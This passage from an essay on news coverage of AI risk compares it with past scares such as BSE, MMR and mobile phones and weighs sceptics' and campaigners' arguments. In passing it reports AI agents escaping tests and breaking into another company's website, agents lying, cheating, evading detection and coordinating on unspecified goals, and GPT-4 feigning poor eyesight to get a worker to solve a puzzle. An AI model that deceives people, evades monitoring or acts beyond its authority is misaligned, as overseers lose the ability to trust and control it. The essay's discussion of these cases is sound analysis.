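Kitzinger and Reilly (1997), in *The rise and fall of risk reporting*, interviewed journalists and their sources about coverage of human genetics research, BSE and "false memory syndrome", the idea that therapy can lead people to remember abuse that never took place. They wanted to know why some risks become headlines while others go unreported. The reasons included competition between sources, the momentum of stories already in the news, reporters' training and the way newsrooms divide subjects among specialists.

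Kitzinger and Reilly found newspapers and television "ill adapted for sustaining high level coverage of long-term threats", though many sociologists at the time thought the press was eager to report risks. Journalists rarely stayed interested when uncertainty dragged on and officials said or did nothing. A slow threat, such as BSE in 1992, gives reporters little new to report.

The interviews covered three subjects in British media before most people read news online, so they are weak evidence about any particular AI story. But the conflict they describe still exists. The statement "Researchers still do not know how to control a system smarter than they are" was equally true in January and June 2024.

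Hiring specialist reporters can partly make up for a lack of newsworthy events. When British newspapers hired environment correspondents in the late 1980s, the new reporters had to justify their salaries, and the papers printed more environmental stories without needing any change in the environment.

For many years, no AI disaster occurred that could put the technology's more extreme risks in the news. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, people who connected AI with risk were mostly thinking of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The connection became common only after the last quarter of 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Well-known experts who took public positions did more than any accident to draw attention to the risk. Twitter posts are a poor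 guide to what the wider public believed, and nobody has reconstructed how the idea spread between users. Still, concern about a technology can rise without an accident if prominent people warn about it publicly.

This counts against the view that news organisations will always ignore a slow threat, but it also shows how fragile attention to AI risk was. Contamination in a river can be measured whatever people think of the chemist, but when warnings come mainly from experts, anything that damages the experts' reputation also weakens the warnings.

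Many signal events had occurred by September 2026. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that fears had intensified in recent weeks as employees of major AI companies resigned, warning of threats to human life. Kasperson and colleagues had included resignations "in conscience" among their signal events in 1988.

### Officials who expect a panic

Officials who expect the public to overreact may say more than their evidence supports, as they did over BSE. Dora (2006) writes in *Health, Hazards and Public Debate*, a World Health Organization study of the episode in four countries, that official statements tended for many years to describe public concern as an irrational "overreaction". An official who sees concern this way will try to calm a worried person who asks a question, and may never answer it.

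Fischhoff describes a similar pattern among people who promote a technology. They first argue that people should accept it because its risks are no greater than those of something they already do. When people still object, the promoters decide that the public must want zero risk, and lecture them on how everything in life is risky. Fischhoff remarks that ad hominem arguments are convenient to use against opponents, but he finds little systematic evidence that the public demands zero risk. People may sensibly refuse a small risk because they would get nothing in return.

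AI researchers have had their own reasons to want less talk about danger. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he has met. Researchers who raise it worry that public discussion of AI risk will bring regulation and a loss of funding, or even another "AI winter", a period when investors and governments lose interest in AI. He also reports that after he co-wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the authors with concerns about its effect on AI research and funding.

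Susanna Hornig Priest, who studies science communication, notes that public officials complain both that journalists cause unnecessary panic and that they fail to warn people adequately. An official who has lived through a disaster that nobody warned about may fear a lack of warning more than panic.

### Ridicule

Yampolskiy has collected names that critics have given to concern about AI and to the people who feel it, including "technopanic", "paranoid", "nerd Apocalypse", "AI weenies" and "mental masturbation". The examples show that some critics felt little need to explain themselves. They do not show how common such language was, because Yampolskiy opposes these critics and selected the examples from many years of articles and blog posts.

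On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky's warning in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. People in the room laughed, and the press secretary commented on the reporter's delivery before turning to the administration's AI policy. The Center for AI Safety's statement, signed by many eminent people, was not published until two months later.

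Nobody at the briefing had claimed that Yudkowsky was wrong, but anyone watching could see that it might be risky to say the same thing in a professional setting. A scientist who privately gives a catastrophe a 5 percent chance may then say nothing in public, and reporters will find fewer scientists willing to be quoted. The apparent agreement among those who do speak makes the next person with doubts more cautious. One chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". According to its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 12*, the chapter covers how scientists and engineers talk about the problem and how policymakers talk "(or not)" about it.

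Ridicule seems to have become less effective quite quickly. Bengio wrote in 2024 that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks from AI, though he thought they still didn't take those risks seriously enough.

### Doubt as a product

An industry that sells something harmful can pay people to cast doubt on the harm. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". Tobacco companies could create doubt without proving that smoking was safe. If they produced a scientist who questioned the evidence, reporters who wanted to be fair would quote one expert on each side, and smokers could conclude that nobody really knew.

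Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, because the developers' salaries, share options and reputations depend on continuing without interference. Bengio also compares them with fossil fuel companies, and writes of powerful lobbies against AI regulation. He adds that developers who face great uncertainty about future risks can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Such developers would be sincere when they reassured the public.

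The comparison between AI companies and tobacco companies is weaker than it first looks. Courts forced tobacco companies to release internal papers, which show executives denying in public what their own scientists had told them. Nobody has produced similar papers from AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and no cigarette manufacturer in the 1960s signed a comparable warning about its product. AI companies spend money on politics, but a company can lobby against a law without misleading anyone about the danger.

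### "Science fiction", "hype" and "a cult"

Few scholars have made the case against AI catastrophe at length in academic journals. The arguments have mostly appeared in newspapers, magazines and speeches, so readers tend to see them in short form, sometimes as only a phrase.

In September 2023 Bill Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a US Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction. The phrase reminds people of killer robots in films, which makes the danger seem fictional, although its appearance in films is not evidence for or against it. Yampolskiy suspects that sensational coverage made this worse. In his view, researchers who had read too many articles about the Terminator began to treat every mention of AI risk as a Hollywood idea. If he is right, alarming coverage can lead people to dismiss the risk.

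Dally's reason was that AI is software, limited by its training and the inputs people give it, and that humans will always decide how much power to hand over. The escapes of 2026 count against this, since nobody had decided to let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of that year's International AI Safety Report, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

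Other critics describe warnings about AI as marketing or a commercial tactic. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A company may well gain from regulation that its smaller rivals cannot afford, which is a reason to give less weight to what it says. But that is no reason to discount a university professor who has no commercial interest in AI, and it has no bearing on whether the systems are dangerous.

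Yampolskiy also argues from commercial interest but concludes the opposite, that developers will understate the danger. Someone who already has a view about AI risk can always find a motive that explains away the other side's statements.

Critics have long compared concern about AI risk to religion. Yampolskiy's collection includes the term "crypto-religious", and in June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, wrote that this concern had become a cult in the tradition of movements that expect the end of the world. People have often wrongly predicted the apocalypse, but that is only a weak reason to be sceptical of a new prediction, because many of the earlier ones rested on scripture, while predictions about AI rest on claims about software that engineers can test.

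Andreessen also argued that AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing, and so will never want to kill anyone. Bengio replies to arguments of this kind that consciousness may not matter. A system that can kill people and has a goal that leads it to do so would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

### The stalled-progress stories

"AI has stopped improving" is a factual claim, and events have tested it. In November 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on its predecessor by less than earlier models had. Within days Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. The reports were right that companies were getting smaller gains from making models larger and training them on more text. *The Information* also described OpenAI's response, which included models that work through a problem at length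 before answering. As the story spread, many commentators left out this new method and said only that AI had hit a wall. The Southwood report had lost its qualifications in the same way.

In December OpenAI announced o3, one of the new reasoning models, which did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming problems. The following July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

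The claim returned in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it a smaller advance than the company's publicity had suggested. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was finally breaking.

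The International AI Safety Report of early 2026, which Bengio chaired, described accelerating capabilities. That summer, AI agents escaped a test run by one company and broke into another company's website. By the end of 2026, the leading models could do programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they had proved mathematical conjectures open for decades.

Newport and Marcus asked a reasonable question about a disappointing product without ridiculing anyone. A wrong forecast can still be a fair reading of the evidence. But the evidence available in August 2025 included the previous month's Olympiad results, and readers who heard only about GPT-5's reception missed that important information.

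The more serious mistake was to treat a slowdown as a reason to postpone safety work. Bengio had complained in 2024 about people who talk as though AI will stay at its current level forever. Even if progress had stalled in 2025, nobody could have known how long the stall would last, and a government that used the time to write rules would have been better prepared when it ended. The stall also wouldn't have fixed any problems with the models already in use.

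### Telling an argument from a dismissal

People who believe that reassurance leaves the world unprepared can come to see every sceptic as part of the problem. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt" that contradicts the scientific consensus, and he includes people who accept the risk but do not act on it, which covers most of humanity. He writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, so he is likely to attribute continued disagreement to ignorance, bias or self-interest. When critics point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he correctly replies that majorities do not settle facts, but the same applies to the consensus among safety researchers that he cites in support of his own view.

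Yampolskiy calls it denial to reject the dangers of existing systems, but scepticism to doubt the dangers of future superintelligence, because the evidence for those is weaker. He also says that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished. Drawing on work by the risk researcher Seth Baum, he separates intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. This distinction is hard to apply, because readers can seldom see a writer's purpose and have to judge by the text. Early AI researchers promised human-level machines within a few years, and Yampolskiy credits the sceptics of the time with improving the field.

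Bengio wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about" because the stakes are so high. This rule is sensible for a government deciding whether to take precautions, but it would be unfair to apply it to journalism, because an article that says the risk is probably low, and explains why, could accurately describe weak evidence. A reader can accept the article's estimate and still want the government to prepare.

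MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) offers a useful way to read a sceptical article. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, was answering a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. It divided his criticisms into eleven that concerned the arguments about AI and eleven based on outward signs, such as what kind of people believe those arguments. Outward signs have some value, since nobody has time to examine every strange idea, but MIRI maintained that they are useful "only to a point". *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says more bluntly that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only question that matters is whether the prediction is correct.

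A reader can test a reassurance by crossing out every sentence about the people who are worried and checking what is left. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic then contains nothing relevant to whether AI is dangerous. Dally and Andreessen each still have a short argument that a reader can check. A review published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, loses almost nothing. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their thesis and names three questions they leave open, so someone who disagrees with the review knows what evidence to look for. The questions are how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

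Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, argues that the risk from AI is low. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that evolution gave humans a drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into AI. LeCun also rejects the fear that a robot told to fetch coffee would destroy whatever stood in its way, saying that its makers would have to be brilliant enough to build it and stupid enough to leave out the obvious safeguards.

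LeCun's argument implies that AI systems would not resist human control unless somebody designed them to. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. LeCun's defenders could answer that these were failures of ordinary safeguards and that engineers will fix them. Unlike a joke about the nerd Apocalypse, LeCun's argument can be tested against further experience with AI agents.

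## The view that coverage exaggerates danger and reassurance corrects it

Many writers on technology think that news coverage makes inventions look more dangerous than they are, that politicians respond with rules, and that the rules harm the public more than the danger would have. On this view, a minister or columnist who reassures people is correcting a mistake. They can point to many past examples. When bicycles spread in the 1880s, people feared that the riding position would cause hernias and curvature of the spine, as MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023) recount in *Health Scares*.

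Critics of such alarms often call them technopanics, a word the American policy analyst Adam Thierer helped to popularise. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use his definition in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*: "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. This definition would also cover a justified response to a real danger. The three writers accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics make levelheaded arguments. They object to "threat inflation", which means exaggerating a danger to frighten people into drastic measures.

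### How an alarm grows

On this view, coverage exaggerates danger partly because bad news attracts more readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on the best cases. That compares only two articles, but there is also experimental evidence. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 headline variants that the website Upworthy had tested on its visitors. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3 percent. Words expressing fear did not raise it, so the study is better evidence that negative headlines attract clicks than that frightening ones do.

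Campaigners then supply the frightening material. Weiss-Blatt traces much of the talk of AI catastrophe to two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, and to a few very rich donors. One campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She wants reporters to tell readers who funds the person giving a warning, as readers would expect in a story about a drug trial.

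Finally, Weiss-Blatt and her co-writers fear that extreme language will lead politicians to adopt rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Their examples are proposals rather than laws, including Yudkowsky's call to shut down the largest AI training runs and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Germany's exit from nuclear power is more useful evidence of what an alarmed government can do. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

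*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, explains why these alarms keep returning. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar worries followed about television, video games and smartphones. Each time, politicians gain by sharing parents' concern and hand the problem to scientists, who start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the previous medium. By the time they have answers, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

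Orben's work is hard to cite in support of more reassurance, because she complains that research is too slow to tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. In *Fixing the Science of Digital Technology Harms* (2025), she and J. Nathan Matias argue that governments may need to act on less evidence than scientists usually demand.

### Who is supposed to be frightening people about AI

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compares the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition in America. Baptists supported the alcohol ban out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because they would profit. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter, and that those who stand to profit usually get what they want.

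His allies disagree about who the bootleggers are. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks has blamed Anthropic and a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Yann LeCun wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Anybody can download and run open models. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Axios, 2026) reports that Huang has said the fears are meant to generate cybersecurity business. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, asked why AI firms want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to *Truth Social posts* (RTL Today, 2026). His question is a good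 one, and it weakens Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the corporate versions of this view with a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. He adds that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. It's hard to see how a marketing plan could have produced these views, though the researchers may still be wrong.

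The stronger part of the case doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Huang told a G20 event in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and that AI could become safer as it advances, as cars did. LeCun took a similar view of that year's escapes by AI agents, blaming them on leaky sandboxes, or badly sealed test environments, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right, a calm article about the escapes is more accurate than a frightening one.

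The trend in car safety does support Huang. Americans now die on the roads at roughly a twentieth of the 1921 rate per mile driven. But the improvement came after a great many deaths, and partly through federal safety standards that Congress authorised in 1966. Cars could improve this way because no crash was bad enough to stop people from building safer cars afterwards.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) also quotes Huang making a claim that is much harder to defend, that there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. A week after that interview, Nvidia released software to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority, and Huang said that society would get the benefits of AI only "if we solve AI safety". TechSpot reported that earlier in the year he had conceded it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists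 entirely.

Sceptics can believe that coverage exaggerates a danger without believing that the danger is zero. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but described the public conversation that September as "absurd and irresponsible".

### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the surgeon Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. For eight of the children, parents or doctors linked the start of behavioural symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The researchers wrote that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately until the matter was settled. British health officials told parents that the combined vaccine was safe.

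The officials were right. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen et al., 2002) followed 537,303 Danish children. After adjusting for other differences, it found that vaccinated children had 0.92 times the autism rate of unvaccinated children. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so a modest increase was still possible. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) followed 657,461 children and found a ratio of 0.93, with a narrower interval of 0.85 to 1.02. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that he had acted dishonestly. Lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had been paying him.

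By then the alarm had caused harm. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles in 14 years.

Many newspapers had given both sides similar space, and readers took this to mean that the evidence was evenly balanced. Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers (2003) found in *Towards a Better Map* that only 23 percent of people surveyed knew that most of the evidence favoured the MMR vaccine. Ministers were also asking for trust only a few years after their assurances that beef was safe had proved wrong.

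Given what was known in 1998, the officials still had good reason to reassure parents. A dozen cases with no comparison group are weak evidence, and American doctors had used MMR since 1971. An official could fairly have told parents that the paper gave them no good reason to refuse the vaccine, but could not have justified saying flatly that no link existed until the large studies that came later.

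### Mobile phones and brain tumours

The fear that phones cause brain tumours had more scientific support. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic". The agency uses this category when there is some sign of a link with cancer but chance or bias could explain it. MacKrill and colleagues note that pickled vegetables and carpentry have the same classification, which few headlines mentioned.

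Much of the concern came from *Interphone*, a 2010 study in 13 countries that compared 2,708 people who had glioma, a type of brain tumour, with healthy people. The tenth of users who had spent the most time on calls had 40 percent higher odds of glioma than people who did not use phones regularly, but regular users as a whole had 19 percent lower odds. A reporter could have used the first figure to write an alarming story or the second to write a reassuring one. Hardly anyone believes that phones protect the brain, so the lower figure suggested a flaw in the comparison. For example, healthy people who rarely used phones may have been less willing to take part, and patients may have misremembered how much they had talked.

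Studies that recorded phone use before anyone fell ill don't rely on patients to remember it accurately. Schüz and colleagues (2022), in *Cellular Telephone Use and the Risk of Brain Tumors*, followed about 776,000 British women for about 14 years, during which 3,268 developed brain tumours. Phone users developed them at 0.97 times the rate of non-users. MacKrill and colleagues also point to American figures showing that diagnoses of brain and other nervous system cancers fell over 15 years in which phone use became widespread. The women in the British study were mostly light users, so it provides weaker evidence about people who talk for hours a day, but a large effect would have shown up in national cancer figures by now.

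The alarm itself can also harm people. MacKrill and colleagues describe an experiment on Wi-Fi, which uses similar radio waves. Highly anxious volunteers who had watched a television documentary about Wi-Fi's possible health effects were more likely to report symptoms after exposure to a fake Wi-Fi signal.

Britain's official advice on mobile phones was more careful than its advice on beef. In 2000 an expert group under Sir William Stewart concluded that the balance of evidence suggested that mobile phones meeting exposure guidelines did no harm. It also noted gaps in knowledge and recommended discouraging children from making non-essential calls.

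### AI warnings that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. The next day, *New Scientist* called such fears exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

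The same report describes a test in which Cornell University researchers had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72. LeCun's supporters can fairly say that withholding the full model protected the public from very little. But readers found text from both versions fairly credible, so the scores do not show that it was harmless. The broader worry proved better founded than the warning about this model. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled largely with machine-written articles.

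Predictions about the 2024 elections failed more clearly. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years and warned about AI's effect on elections. The Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found 16 AI fakes that had spread widely during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no evidence that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, judged that half of the examples were not meant to deceive anyone.

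It is less clear what we can infer from these failures about other warnings. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent should expect it not to happen nine times out of ten. In 2004 the World Health Organization warned that bird flu could kill millions, and MacKrill and colleagues compared this with 457 deaths by 2023. It is fair to complain that the word "could" makes such a warning almost impossible to refute, but the low death toll does not prove that the risk was small in 2004. A warning that leads people to prevent a harm will also look like a false alarm afterwards.

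Some people also dismiss warnings too early. In August 2025 Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because AI had not spiralled into uncontrollable superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Few of the people he was criticising had expected that to happen by then.

### Why lists of scandals mislead

When a reassurance fails badly enough, a judge may spend years investigating it, but nobody holds an inquiry into a minister who correctly said that a product was safe. The cases that historians and campaigners know about are therefore very unrepresentative of reassurances as a whole.

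The distortion could be large. Suppose officials issue 1,000 reassurances, of which 50 prove wrong. Inquiries and books cover 40 of the 50 failures but only 2 of the 950 successes. Someone who reads all of this literature will find 42 cases, and the officials were wrong in 40 of them. That is a failure rate of 95 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

Lists of false alarms have the same fault in reverse. MacKrill and colleagues define health scares as threats "later shown to be unfounded", so an alarm that proves justified can't be on their list. Critics of regulation also choose their own examples. In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had cited as needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. This is a reason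 to be cautious about the critics' lists, but it doesn't show what proportion of all alarms are false, because the critics picked the cases.

A fair sample has to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Drug approvals come close, since each is a public judgment that a medicine's benefits outweigh its known risks. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Manufacturers withdrew three over safety, about 1 percent, but 71, or 32 percent, had some significant safety event, usually a new official warning. So even with a complete list, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure.

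To estimate how often reassurance about technology in general fails, a researcher could collect every public statement about safety that a set of regulators, companies and newspapers made in a given year. People who did not know the outcomes would record what each speaker ruled out, for whom, over what period and how firmly. Others would check the outcomes after a fixed interval, long enough for slow harms to appear. Warnings from the same year would need the same treatment, with a note of any precautions they had prompted. No one appears to have done this for new technologies, so the failure rate is unknown.

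### When the two mistakes differ in cost

Even if a study found that reassurances are right 95 times in 100, people worried about catastrophe would reply that the other five matter more. A wrong warning wastes some money and effort, but a wrong reassurance about a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI could lead to enormous and permanent losses. It may therefore be sensible to prepare for a danger that will probably never arrive.

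In this argument, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss from the disaster multiplied by the disaster's probability and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The table applies this test, using invented figures, to a disaster that would cost 10 trillion dollars.

| | Emergency planning | A broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $100 billion |
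| Share of the risk it removes | One half | One tenth |
| Probability above which it is worthwhile | 0.02 percent | 10 percent |

The planning is worthwhile even if the disaster is very unlikely, but the ban is justified only if the probability is at least 500 times as high. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the response.

Opponents of regulation put AI policy much closer to the right-hand column. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that slowing AI will cost lives, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The language is absurd, but the harm may be real, since the death of someone waiting for a delayed medicine is also irreversible. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* adds that authority acquired to manage hypothetical risks "tends to persist and expand". If so, a precaution can be as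 hard to reverse as the technology. But Fortune (2026) pointed out in reply to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The MMR scare shows how easily people can misjudge the harm a precaution can do. Separate vaccines would have left children unprotected for longer between injections, but they sounded like a minor precaution against a lifelong disability. Many worried parents put off vaccination.

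The unequal-costs argument has a deeper problem when the possible loss is the whole human future, because even a tiny probability of that loss can justify almost any measure. Weiss-Blatt objects in Freethink that this reasoning leads people to treat everything as permissible. Yudkowsky has written that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs. But a nuclear war would also be a catastrophe, so the argument counts against his remedy as well as for it. Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule against taking risks forbids every option, including the precautions.

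Thierer would instead let experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it, and use targeted laws against specific abuses. This approach would have worked well for bicycles and phones, but it works badly where harm could arrive faster than a government can legislate. The unequal-costs argument is most convincing in those cases, and for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as monitoring, incident reporting and emergency plans.

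Firm reassurance is sometimes justified even when the feared outcome is catastrophic. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced about as many similar collisions as a million runs of the collider's whole research programme. Critics objected that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while those made by the collider might stay inside it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then showed that very dense stars would have trapped even the fast-moving black holes, and that those stars still exist. Huang has no comparable evidence for his 0 percent, because there is no natural precedent for a machine more intelligent than people.

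## The view that talk of AI catastrophe hides present harms

Some critics of the AI industry think the argument over extinction, whoever wins it, takes attention away from people AI is already harming. On this view, the public hears too much about one kind of danger and too little about others, so warnings of catastrophe can also lead people to underestimate other risks.

The best-known of these critics are Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute; Alex Hanna, who directs research there; and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers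 of wages. Software can cause this sort of harm without being very capable. Detroit police, for example, arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter.

Wink (2026), in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*, summarises Hanna and Bender's book *The AI Con* as saying that enthusiasts and doomsayers both expect far more of the technology than it will deliver. Exaggeration can also do damage. In the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, Gebru says that when Meta announced a model that translated 200 languages, some potential investors told small organisations building tools for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages to close.

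Hanna and Bender underestimated the technology. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, but by the end of 2026 such models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Their belief that catastrophe is a fantasy depends partly on this comparison, though their list of harms does not.

### How warnings could help the companies

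Gebru objects that talk of catastrophe "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" (quoted in Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*). A company whose software rejects qualified job applicants can then blame a powerful technology that nobody fully understands, instead of its own decision to sell the software.

Fear may also help to sell the product. In its 2023 safety document for GPT-4, OpenAI described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the document left out the humans' prompts and interventions, and suggests that such stories are excellent advertising.

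The journal *Nature* added two objections in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that company executives and technologists come to dominate the discussion, to the exclusion of other communities. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention, but this doesn't answer the objection that other communities are excluded.

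Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives make present harms look small by talking about enormous future ones. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. His argument reverses the usual comparison with cigarette executives, who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could cause human extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

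This sequence is weak evidence that the warning caused the weakening. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans social scoring and regulates AI in hiring, lending and policing, so lawmakers had not forgotten present harms. When the Commission proposed delaying many of these rules in November 2025, it cited competitiveness and unfinished technical standards. Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as a possible industry tactic, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

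*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. Investment in AI rose as talk of extinction spread, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the talk had attracted the money, critics would have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

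### AI as a normal technology

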